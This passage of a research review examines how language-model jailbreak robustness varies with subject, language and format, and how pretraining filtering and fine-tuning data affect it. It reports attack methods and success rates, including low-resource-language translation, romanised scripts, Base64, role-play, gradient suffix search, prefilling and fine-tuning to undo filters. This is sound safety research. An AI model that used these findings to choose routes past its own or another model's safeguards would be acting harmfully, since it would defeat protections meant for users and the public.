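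Government testers often report how much expert time an attack takes. AISI found a 40-fold increase in the time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, gives a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. The latest models from some providers took about 30 minutes to break, and those from others took about five hours. Davies found that a model's capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and attributes the improvement to companies' work on safeguards. Howe and colleagues likewise found that size alone is an unreliable defence.

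### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it protects against | Main cost | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT, LAT and MixAT | Altered versions of the training requests | About 20 points of XSTest compliance on Llama3-8B | 77% to 94% of requests broken by at least one of five attacks |
| DAT | The same, plus natural prompts like those it generates | About 20 points of XSTest compliance on Llama3-8B | 36% broken by at least one of five attacks |
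| Circuit breaking | Harmful content, whatever the prompt | Unclear | 100% ASR for the adaptive attack of Nasr and colleagues |
| Reminder, Spotlighting and output check | Harmful requests in general | 10 to 18 points more false refusals on XSTest | 12% to 45% broken within ten attempts |
| Probe and exchange classifier | One chosen subject | 0.05% of traffic refused, little computation | One high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts |

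The last column mixes different attackers and definitions of success, so it can't be used to rank the methods. But the classifiers have the best evidence, because many paid attackers tried to break them and the refusal rate comes from real traffic. Their results are partly due to covering a single subject, and a developer would need new training data for each additional one.

Classifiers also protect only models that the developer runs itself. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without them, so the robustness of open-weight models has to come from training. Davies reports that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

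## Whether robustness varies with subject, language and format

If a model's robustness comes from its training, it should be less robust in domains that its training covered poorly. Early work on image classifiers supported this idea, but also showed that robustness depends on more than the amount of data.

### Results from image classifiers

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that learning to withstand attacks can take far more examples than learning to be accurate. In their main example, a classifier has to tell apart two classes of points with d noisy features. A single labelled example can be enough for 99% accuracy. But if an attacker may shift every feature by up to ε, the number of examples needed is at least proportional to

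ε² × √d / log d

whatever the learning method.

Suppose there are 10,000 features, each averaging +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 4. A classifier scores a new point by multiplying each of its features by the same feature of one labelled example and adding the products. Points in the example's class score 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1,700, so the classifier is almost always right. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.5 can lower the score by about 16,000, because the classifier also gives weight to the noise in its one example. If the classifier uses the average of 25 examples instead, the same attack lowers the score by only about 5,400 and fails.

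The size of the gap depends on the kind of data. When every feature can take only two values, a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer value needs about as few examples for robustness as for ordinary accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues suggest this is one reason why classifiers of handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, reached about 90% accuracy under attack. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, a classifier with about 87% ordinary accuracy reached 47% under attack. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes later theoretical work that also found a gap whose size depends on the data distribution.

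Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, changed the look of images while keeping their subjects, labels and number the same. Pushing the pixel values in CIFAR10 towards the extremes raised the accuracy of adversarially trained models under attack from 43.2% to 79.7%, while their ordinary accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. Reducing pictures of clothing to outlines lowered accuracy after ordinary training from 92.7% to 88.3%, but raised accuracy under attack after adversarial training from 65.3% to 86.6%. A model's ordinary accuracy in a domain can therefore be a poor guide to its robustness there. Ding and colleagues tested two explanations, the distance between classes and the room available to the attacker, but neither fully accounted for the results.

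These attackers could make only small numerical changes, whereas someone attacking a language model can rewrite the whole request. The image results are a reason to look for differences between domains of text, but they don't predict which domains will be weak.

### Mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes the main hypothesis for language models, which it calls *mismatched generalisation*. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand some inputs that it never learned to refuse. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) defines mismatched generalisation as the part of the pretraining domain that the safety data do not cover. It distinguishes this from a lack of robustness, in which the safety data cover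 a harmful subject but with too few examples.

The hypothesis implies that an input can be dangerous only if the model understands it. Wei and colleagues tested this with 32 harmful requests written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. GPT-3.5 gave unclear or irrelevant answers to 91% of them and harmful answers to 3%. GPT-4, which could read Base64, gave harmful answers to 34%. Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained against harmful role-play, resisted every role-play attack but answered 38% of the encoded requests. These models are long out of date, and Wei and colleagues call their evidence indirect because they could not see the training data.

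*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the hypothesis by combining attacks that a model resists individually. A combination might succeed because it lies outside the safety data or because each part weakens refusal a little, so this kind of test can't isolate the cause.

If the hypothesis is right, a model should be weakest at a moderate distance from familiar data, where it still understands the request but refuses less reliably. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Why Does Weak-OOD Help?*, found this pattern in models that read images. They write the probability of a successful attack as

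A = I × (1 − r) × q

where I is the probability that the model still grasps the harmful intent, r is the probability that it then refuses, and q is the probability that an answer is harmful if the model grasps the intent and doesn't refuse. They cut harmful images into blocks, shuffled the blocks, and showed the results to GPT-5.

| Blocks shuffled | None | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
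| Requests refused | 97.7% | 91.1% | 90.4% | 86.0% | 85.2% |
| Average severity of the answers | 1.45 | 2.24 | 2.06 | 1.92 | 1.73 |

Refusals kept falling as the shuffling increased, but the answers were most harmful after the mildest shuffling. The effect of shuffling also depended on safety training. A version of the open model LLaVA with extra safety training never complied when the images were intact, but mild shuffling made attacks succeed. The standard versions often complied even with intact images, so shuffling mostly made attacks less successful.

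Zhou and colleagues say that a gap between pretraining and safety training would explain these results, but that they have not shown it to be the cause. Their evidence about whether GPT-5 understands the requests is also weak. GPT-5 was right only 5.6% of the time when asked whether requests with intact images were harmful or harmless. This is far below chance, so the question probably measured something other than understanding.

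### Evidence by subject

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models for MLCommons, an organisation that runs AI benchmarks. They sent 24 requests in each of 11 categories, first unchanged and then rewritten with known jailbreaks. The table shows the share of answers that an automatic judge classified as unsafe.

| Category | Plain request | Under attack |
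|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 16.87% |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 19.74% |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% |

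The highest rate is 13 times the lowest for plain requests, but only about 1.5 times the lowest under attack. The plain rates also don't predict which category is weakest under attack. Sexual content has the highest plain rate but is among the five safest categories under attack. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.5, which could easily be chance with 11 categories. Maple, Yucel and colleagues suggest that the gap between the two rates is largest for violent crimes and weapons because models usually refuse these requests when they are plain, which leaves more refusals for a jailbreak to remove.

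Even the remaining differences under attack may be due to chance. If every category had the same true rate, and the rates for individual requests had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, samples of 24 requests per category would typically produce a range of about eight points across 11 categories, which matches the range in the benchmark.

Judge errors could also produce differences of this size. On a set of answers labelled by people, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because they would give an overall unsafe rate of at least 37.9%, and the reported rate is 18.65%. The judge's true error rate in each category is unknown. The rules also differ between categories. In most, an answer that treats the harmful act as acceptable counts as unsafe even if it gives no useful help, but this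 doesn't apply to privacy or sexual content.

In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a much larger difference between subjects. They attacked the 2023 model Llama-2-7B with 520 harmful requests under six conditions: the default one and five system prompts that gave the model a personality. Of the requests about terrorism, 67% failed under all six conditions, compared with 12% of those about malicious software. Only 12 requests were about terrorism, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 35% to 90%, but even 35% is well above the figure for malicious software.

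Park and colleagues suggest that safety training protects some subjects better than others, particularly those involving direct threats to life. The MLCommons results are weak evidence for the same pattern, with rates of 16.67% for violent crimes and 20.45% for non-violent ones. But Park and colleagues used one model and one attack for their comparison. The attack's success rate rose from 1.5% under the default condition to 54% when the system prompt described a conscientious person. Under the default condition alone, almost every request would have failed, whatever its subject.

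### Evidence by language

An attacker's goal usually determines the subject, but the attacker can choose the language. The worst case for a given request is therefore at least as bad as the result in the language where the model is least robust, among those the attacker can use. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, cites an earlier finding that attacks on GPT-4 succeeded 79% of the time when requests were translated into low-resource languages, which have little training text, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages.

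Small open models still show a large gap between languages. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated 385 harmful requests into 17 other languages and sent them to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They grouped the languages into four tiers by the amount of training text available. For Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate rose from about 8% in the top tier to over 70% in the lower two, and reached 97% for Zulu and 100% for Yoruba.

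The highest figures probably overstate the danger, because any answer other than a refusal counted as a success, even an irrelevant answer from a model that had misunderstood a request in Yoruba. Ifebi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless requests using the models' activations. The classifiers did well in the top three tiers, even for languages in which the models often complied, such as Swahili. The models apparently represented the harm but did not refuse, which fits mismatched generalisation. For Yoruba and Zulu, the classifiers did little better than chance in the later layers, so the models may not have understood those requests. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports a similar failure to refuse in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For most pairs of model and language, harmful prompts produced less than 10%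 of the internal refusal signal that English ones did.

The amount of text in a language doesn't explain all the results. Writing Korean or Chinese requests in Latin letters raised the ASR on Llama to 99% and 97%, although both languages are in the top two tiers. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that this weakness depends on the script. The Scottish Gaelic results on Qwen2.5-7B are hard to reconcile with that, because the ASR was 90% for translated requests and 0% after conversion to Latin letters, which Gaelic already uses. The conversion should have changed very little, so the conversion or the scoring may have been faulty.

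Some leading models show the opposite pattern. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) cites a concurrent study in which English requests could draw harmful answers from certain frontier systems more often than requests in lower-resource languages did. That study attributes part of the reversal to the limited abilities of weaker models, so a low rate of harmful answers in a language doesn't always mean that safety training works in that language.

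The main experiment in *ROK-FORTRESS* compares English and Korean versions of 1,235 jailbreak prompts about national security and public safety. The models gave less harmful answers in Korean. Lee and colleagues then removed the jailbreaks and asked for the same information directly. Closed models were still slightly safer in Korean, but open models were now safer in English. Part of the apparent safety in Korean therefore came from jailbreaks that worked less well in translation.

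### Formats, code and rare tokens

In the MLCommons benchmark, the format of an attack made more difference than its subject. Role-play and templates produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and requests wrapped in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encodings, direct commands to ignore the rules and small changes to the text did so 12.0% to 14.9% of the time. The low rate for encodings may mean that the models refused, or only that they couldn't decode the requests. The evidence of improvement is better for stronger models. In Franco's tests, fixed templates, including ciphers, almost never worked against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which can presumably read simple ciphers.

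In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, Geiping, Stein and colleagues (2024) used automatic searches to find strings that made open models such as Llama 2 reveal hidden instructions, output chosen web addresses or write without stopping. Many of the strings resembled program code, and some used "glitch" tokens, which are in a model's vocabulary but behave strangely, typically because they hardly appear in its training text. The researchers attributed many of the attacks to pretraining on code and recommended removing glitch tokens from vocabularies. But a string's form is weak evidence of why it works, since a search may produce code-like strings partly because of the tokens it is allowed to use. Comparing models pretrained with and without code would be a better test.

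### Whether the training data is the cause

A weakness in one domain could come from the training data, but also from the difficulty of the requests, the choice of attack, errors by the judge or the developer's priorities. The studies differ in which of these they can rule out.

| Study | Same requests in each domain | More than one attack | Evidence that doesn't need a judge | Training data varied |
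|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maple, Yucel and colleagues (subject) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Park and colleagues (subject) | No | No | No | No |
| Ifebi and colleagues (language) | Yes | Yes | Yes, from activations | No |
| Lee and colleagues (language) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Zhou and colleagues (image format) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Safety training only |
| Ding and colleagues (image format) | Yes | No | Yes, from correct labels | Yes |

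Comparisons between subjects are the hardest to interpret because the requests have to differ. A request about terrorism may be more obviously harmful than one about malicious software, or the model may be less capable of answering it. Researchers could reduce this problem by matching requests on how harmful people consider them and how well a version of the model without safety training answers them.

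The developer's priorities are harder to separate from the data, because they partly determine what the safety data contain. If a developer writes more examples of refusals about terrorism than about malware, the resulting difference in robustness comes from training data, but not from pretraining data, so counting pretraining documents on each subject would not predict it. Developers can also protect a subject with filters, which do not change the model itself.

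There is some evidence on which stage of training matters for differences between languages. *LSR* (2026), a paper on West African languages, cites an earlier finding that reinforcement learning from human feedback cut harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones. *LSR* attributes this gap to safety data that favours high-resource languages. Alternatively, pretraining may have given the models too weak a grasp of low-resource languages for safety training to carry over. The two explanations suggest different remedies, and success rates alone are not enough to distinguish between them.

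Ding and colleagues could attribute their results to the data because they retrained the same kind of model on altered images. The comparisons of subjects and languages all used already trained models whose training data the researchers did not control. These comparisons show that robustness can vary between domains, most clearly between languages in small open models. To find out whether the data causes this variation, researchers would need to train models on different data and attack them in the same way.

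## What changing the pretraining data does to robustness

Comparing released models can't isolate the effect of training data on robustness, because the models differ in too many other ways. Researchers have to train several models from scratch on different data mixtures, keeping the architecture, the number of training tokens and the training settings the same. They then run the same attacks on each model and score the responses with the same judge. If robustness varies more between mixtures than between repeated training runs on the same mixture, the data is the cause.

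Even when researchers train models from scratch, they can't change just one thing about the training data. If they remove documents, they have to repeat others or add new ones to reach the same number of tokens. If they add documents without removing any, one model trains on more text than the other. Training from scratch is also expensive, so experiments to date have used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

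### Removing knowledge of biological threats

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They wanted to know whether a model that reads little about biological threats stays ignorant of them under attack. Their filter has two stages:

1. A blocklist of 6,178 technical terms flags every document that contains at least two of them.
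2. A small classifier reads the flagged documents and removes those it considers related to biological threats.

The first stage only matches words, so it needs little computation, and it passed about 92% of the pretraining documents. The second stage used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. On two labelled test sets, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were relevant.

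Most of the filtering in the experiment used the blocklist alone. For the "strong filter" model, O'Brien and colleagues removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was about 8% of the web text in the main part of training and 9% of the more scientific text in the last 50 billion tokens. The "weak filter" model differed only in those last 50 billion tokens, where the classifier restored about half of the flagged documents.

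The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this exam, so they also reported results without the 405 questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone.

| Model | All questions | Without the guessable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% |
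| Strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 33.9% |

Random guessing scores 25%, so on the harder set the filters removed about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. In another version of the exam, the prompt left out the choices, and the evaluators compared the probabilities the model gave to the four answers. The filtered models then scored no better than chance, while the unfiltered one scored 36.3%. Filtering hardly changed scores on general knowledge and common sense.

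O'Brien and colleagues also tried two attacks through the prompt. One put 16 worked examples before the question, and the other used a gradient search to find a single string that would work on many questions. The filtered models resisted both attacks better than the unfiltered one. Filtering gave more protection than circuit breaking against the string, on average, but less against the worked examples. Models with both defences resisted the worked examples.

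These models had no safety training, so there were no refusals for a jailbreak to overcome. The attacks could only help a model recall or guess the right answer. The results show that filtering limits what a prompt can extract, but not how a filtered chat assistant would respond to a jailbreak.

Filtering the pretraining data has its strongest results against attackers who can change the weights. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted throughout, whereas earlier defences had generally failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' scores on the biothreat questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls filtering a promising way to make downloadable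 models resist tampering.

The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a determined attacker could continue for much longer. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training material to be harder to get than computing time. The WMDP datasets and exams cost more than $200,000 to make, and real weapons research would be harder to collect than these harmless substitutes.

Filtering the pretraining data does not stop a model from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked each question with and without its abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using it, but an attack that combined fine-tuning with the abstracts defeated every defence tested.

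A search tool could give a filtered model the same information, although someone who can find the right paper may gain little from having a model read it. A company that runs its own model may even find this limit of filtering useful, because it could give trusted users access to a database of sensitive papers and give everyone else only the filtered model.

### Filtering single tokens

A document filter misses short passages in otherwise harmless documents, and such passages can teach a model a lot. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) give the example of GPT-2, which learned some basic French from a few phrases quoted in English documents. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and used a classifier to mark each medical token. In one version, the marked tokens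 stayed in the input but the model was not trained to predict them, and in the other, a placeholder replaced them.

Replacing the tokens had a larger effect than filtering documents. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams but, except in biology, did only slightly worse in other subjects.

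The exact figure of 7,000 is uncertain. Training tokens grew in proportion to model size, so computation grew with the square of the size, and the largest model used about 870 times as much computation as the smallest. The factor of 7,000 therefore seems to depend on extending the trend below the smallest model in the series.

Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned their models on medical papers until each model predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. At the largest size, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much text to reach that point as a model whose medical knowledge they had tried to remove after training. They did not test jailbreak prompts in their main experiments.

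*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used the same kind of fine-tuning test and found that document filtering was easy to undo. Its filtered one-billion-parameter model caught up with the unfiltered one after fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers. This is far fewer than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two tests measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, while answering an exam question requires a particular fact. The models in *DETER* were also smaller and had much less pretraining. A claim that a model resists a certain amount of fine-tuning should therefore specify what the attacker was trying to recover.

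They then made the filtered model harder to retrain. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Catching up then took 2.1 million tokens of text, about 20 times as much as with filtering alone, but still only about 0.01% of the text used in pretraining.

### Teaching a model to refuse during pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) changed the pretraining data to make models less willing to comply with harmful requests. They scored web text for harmfulness and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of it. After the same kind of safety training, all the models refused nearly every plain harmful request. They then fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics problems, which is known to weaken refusals, and sent plain harmful requests again.

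| Pretraining data | ASR after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Plus harmful text rewritten to explain the harm | 33.6% |
| Plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Plus texts that teach moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Plus harmful text marked with warning tags | 8.4% |

The fall from 38.8% to 8.4% shows that refusals learned in pretraining can survive later training better. It does not measure resistance to jailbreaks, because nobody searched for a prompt that would work. Maini and colleagues conclude from the second row that a model has to see unsafe text to learn how to respond to it. But if each model had answered 500 requests, a difference of five points could easily be due to chance.

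O'Brien and colleagues attacked two models from this project, one trained on ordinary data and one on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on examples of compliance, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts that began with such examples. Circuit breaking was an effective defence.

Both models resisted the universal gradient attack fairly well, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the search tried only 1,280 candidates (five steps of 256), compared with 256,000 in the standard version. The results also concern filtering more than they concern the rewritten texts and refusals, which produced most of the improvement in the table.

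### Adding toxic text on purpose

Adding some harmful text to the training data could make a model safer if the model has to learn to recognise such text in order to avoid it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, using models of about one billion parameters. They kept the amount of clean web text constant and added different amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content, ranging from 0% to 25% of the data. They trained two models on each mixture.

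Their reasoning is about how a model stores concepts. A network represents many features as directions in a space with fewer dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues define a feature's *entanglement* as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other. With N features in M dimensions, the highest entanglement is at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M))

When a network represents 12 features in four dimensions, at least two of them must overlap, with an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.43 or more. In a tiny network of this size, the features of an underrepresented kind of data overlapped more than the rest, but the overlap shrank as the network saw more examples of that data. If the same happens with toxicity, training a model on toxic text could let a developer suppress its toxicity with less damage to its other abilities.

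*Activation steering* can reduce toxic output by shifting some of a model's activations away from the direction associated with toxic text while it writes. Without steering, the model trained with 10% toxic data scored 49.5 out of 100 for toxicity, compared with 41.4 for the model trained without toxic data. With weak steering, the first model's score fell to 16.3, while the second's fell only to 36.3. Adding toxic data also made preference training more effective but hardly helped ordinary fine-tuning.

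They then ran the gradient suffix attack of Zou and colleagues, known as GCG, on 200 harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | ASR without steering | ASR with strong steering |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80% | 46% |
| 10% toxic | 82% | 38.5% |

Changing the data alone made no difference to the attack success rate. With steering, the gap was 7.5 points, which could be due to chance given two independent samples of 200 requests. Nearly all of the improvement came from steering, and its effect may be overstated if the attack was optimized against the unsteered model. That mistake made filters look far too strong in the tests of Chen and colleagues.

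Strong steering also did more damage to the model trained on toxic data. Its loss on ordinary text rose by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model. Its *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, therefore rose by 84%, compared with 32% for the clean model. A model that writes less coherently may give fewer harmful answers for that reason alone.

It is fairer to compare medium steering of the toxic-data model with strong steering of the clean one, because the two models then had almost the same loss. At those settings, the toxic-data model was much less toxic on one test (8.2 against 19.8) and slightly more toxic on another (14.3 against 13.3). So there is some evidence that toxic data makes toxicity easier to control, but very little that it protects against jailbreaks.

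### Safety verdicts inside the training text

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, inserted a verdict after each passage of up to about 100 words, without rewriting the text. An automatic classifier judged whether the passage was safe and, if not, named the kind of harm. The document ended after an unsafe verdict, so the model learned to stop. Later fine-tuning used the same format to teach the model to judge the user's request and, as it wrote, its own answer.

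In their main experiment, this model had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. They attacked it with GCG and with *prefilling*, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. It had a lower ASR than either a standard model or the model released with *Safety Pretraining*, which both attacks often broke. They also trained a model that saw the verdicts only in fine-tuning. It recognised 80% of unsafe answers, compared with 91% for the model that had seen the verdicts since pretraining, and attacks more easily stopped it from judging its answers.

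Most of this protection disappears when the attacker controls the model completely. Li, Tang and colleagues assumed that the developer could mix some safety examples into a customer's fine-tuning data and prompt the model to begin its response with a verdict. Without these two measures, fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the attack success rate from 7% to 79.5%.

Li, Tang and colleagues also built an artificial world to test whether safe data is enough to produce a safe model. Its texts describe which invented drugs cause which outcomes. A text may describe a drug's side effects, but it counts as unsafe if it starts from a harmful outcome and names a drug to cause it. They trained small models on different versions of these texts and tested them with prefilling and after harmless fine-tuning.

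| Training text | ASR, prefilling | ASR, after fine-tuning | Accuracy on permitted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe texts removed | 30.6% | 43.2% | 73.5% |
| All mentions of harmful outcomes removed | near zero | near zero | 53.9% |
| Unsafe texts removed, verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% | 75.0% |

The training data for the model in the first row contained no answers to harmful questions, but the model could derive one by reversing what it had learned about side effects. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the emergence of unsafe abilities from harmless data as an open question for real models. The second row shows that removing the underlying facts works but makes the model less useful. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because the permitted questions include ones about side effects.

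### Knowledge and compliance

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering worked against biological knowledge because a scientific fact is precise and appears in relatively few documents, so a filter can remove most of its sources. They suggest that it didn't work against compliance with harmful requests because a tendency to go along with a request, or to insult people, doesn't depend on any particular fact, and a model can learn it from almost any text.

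The difference is easier to see if a harmful answer requires the model both to comply and to get the facts right:

probability of a harmful answer = c × k

Let c be the probability that the model complies, and k the probability that a compliant answer is correct. Safety training lowers c, and filtering the pretraining data lowers k. Suppose a jailbreak raises c from 0.01 to 0.9. If k is 0.8, the probability of a harmful answer, ck, rises from 0.8% to 72%. If filtering has cut k to 0.1, it rises only from 0.1% to 9%. Putting the missing facts in the prompt can raise k again. For an insult, k is close to 1 in any fluent model, so filtering out facts does little to prevent it.

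A judge that counts every non-refusal as a success measures only c, so it would not detect the benefit of removing knowledge.

The results from the artificial drug world fit this account. The attacks worked when only the unsafe texts were removed and the facts were left in place, but not when the facts were removed.

The related idea that a model must know harmful text to avoid it has weaker support. In *Safety Pretraining*, the large improvements came from showing the model harmful material together with text that explained, refused or labelled it. The verdicts of Li, Tang and colleagues also helped a model trained on web text that was already fairly clean. Only Li, Chen and colleagues added raw toxic text by itself, and that did not lower the ASR without steering.

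Rathi and Radford found that a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows little about. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model whose pretraining data had medical tokens replaced refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. But the document-filtered model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-replaced model only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That distinction would not work for toxicity, because toxic remarks consist largely of ordinary words.

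The explanation remains a hypothesis, because the studies of knowledge and of compliance used different models, training and measures of success. A direct test would train four models of the same size: one on all the data, one without the dangerous facts, one without examples of harmful compliance, and one without either. All four would get the same safety training and be tested on the same jailbreaks, with compliance and correctness scored separately. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, removing the facts should lower correctness under attack, while removing the examples should have little effect on compliance.

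### Adaptive attacks and larger models

| Study | Largest model | Attacks through the prompt | Adapted to the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Worked examples, gradient search, facts in the prompt | Partly |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | None in the main experiments | Fine-tuning only |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | None | Fine-tuning only |
| Maini and colleagues | 1.7 billion | Plain requests | No |
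| Li, Chen and colleagues | 1 billion | Gradient search | Unclear |
| Li, Tang and colleagues | 4 billion | Gradient search, prefilling | In the artificial world |

The fine-tuning attacks were better adapted than the others. Rathi and Radford chose, for each model, the learning rate that undid the defence fastest, and so did Glarou and Jaggi. O'Brien and colleagues used what they knew about the filtering to supply the missing facts in the prompt, and that attack worked.

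The attacks on compliance were weaker. An attacker who knew about the safety verdicts would try to make the model judge its own harmful answer as safe. Li, Tang and colleagues tried something similar in the artificial world by prefilling a safe verdict, but in the main experiment they prefilled only the opening of a harmful answer. The low attack success rates in the main experiment may not hold against an attacker who targets the verdict.

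It is also unclear how far these results apply to larger models. Li, Tang and colleagues found that the verdicts helped at every size from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. But models trained on the verdicts only during fine-tuning got better at recognising unsafe text quickly as size increased, so part of the advantage of starting in pretraining may shrink in larger models.

Rathi and Radford found that the gap in medical ability between filtered and unfiltered models widened with model size. But in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the amount of training text needed to undo document filtering fell slightly, from 130,000 to 100,000 tokens, as the models grew ninefold. Filtering may therefore reduce ability more in larger models without being any harder to undo.

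Rathi and Radford warn that the first trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. Suppose one document in 10,000 is dangerous and the filter catches 98% of the dangerous ones. In the 410 million web documents of *Deep Ignorance*, about 820 dangerous documents would get through. In a collection 30 times larger, about 24,600 would, roughly as many as O'Brien and colleagues used in their fine-tuning attack. Their model resisted fine-tuning on that many documents, but a larger model might learn more from each one.

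*Deep Ignorance* also tested filtering on a model that would have known relatively little about the subject anyway. Without filtering, the model scored 52.8% on the full WMDP-Bio exam, compared with 72.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly larger.

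## What fine-tuning data and planted examples do to robustness

Few organisations pretrain a language model, but many fine-tune one on their own documents. Fine-tuning takes much less data than changing a pretraining mixture, so researchers can test many datasets on the same model. They have found that even harmless examples can weaken refusals and a small number of planted examples can create a failure that ordinary tests miss.

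### Six datasets, one model

Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B separately on six sets of questions and answers. They stopped every run at the same loss to keep the amount of training comparable. They then attacked each model with three gradient-based searches, making five attempts per request with each search. They also sent all 400 HarmBench requests without an attack.

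| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Average ASR of the three attacks | ASR of plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.8% | 17.0% |
| Electrical engineering | 1,131 | 20.0% | 17.0% |
| General instructions | 52,002 | 20.4% | 17.5% |
| Legal | 500 | 21.7% | 17.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 476 | 21.7% | 17.8% |
| Harmful answers, first set | 4,948 | 42.5% | 57.0% |
| Harmful answers, second set | 4,994 | 61.7% | 62.3% |

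Pandey and colleagues conclude that legal and cybersecurity data made the model more vulnerable, but the evidence is weak. They tested each attack on only 80 requests, so a single request changes an attack's success rate by 1.25 percentage points. Across the three attacks, the legal and cybersecurity models each failed 7 more times in 240 tests than the original, and the model trained on general instructions failed 4 more times. The legal model's largest increase was from 11 to 15 failures, under the suffix search of Zou and colleagues. The results by category show that it did better than the original on at least one of those requests. If it did worse on five and better on one, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 22% of the time. On the 400 plain requests, legal data added two failures and cybersecurity data added three.

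The effect of the harmful data is far too large to be due to chance, but the attacks were too weak to show the worst case. The model trained on the first harmful set complied with 57% of plain requests and only 42.5% of attacked ones, although the two tests used different numbers of requests. A stronger attack, which alters embeddings instead of text, succeeded 62.5% of the time on the original model. After 500 steps of fine-tuning on any of the six datasets, it succeeded between 57.5% and 70% of the time. Harmful data therefore made the model much easier to break but had much less effect on what a strong attacker could achieve.

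### Explaining the differences by features of the data

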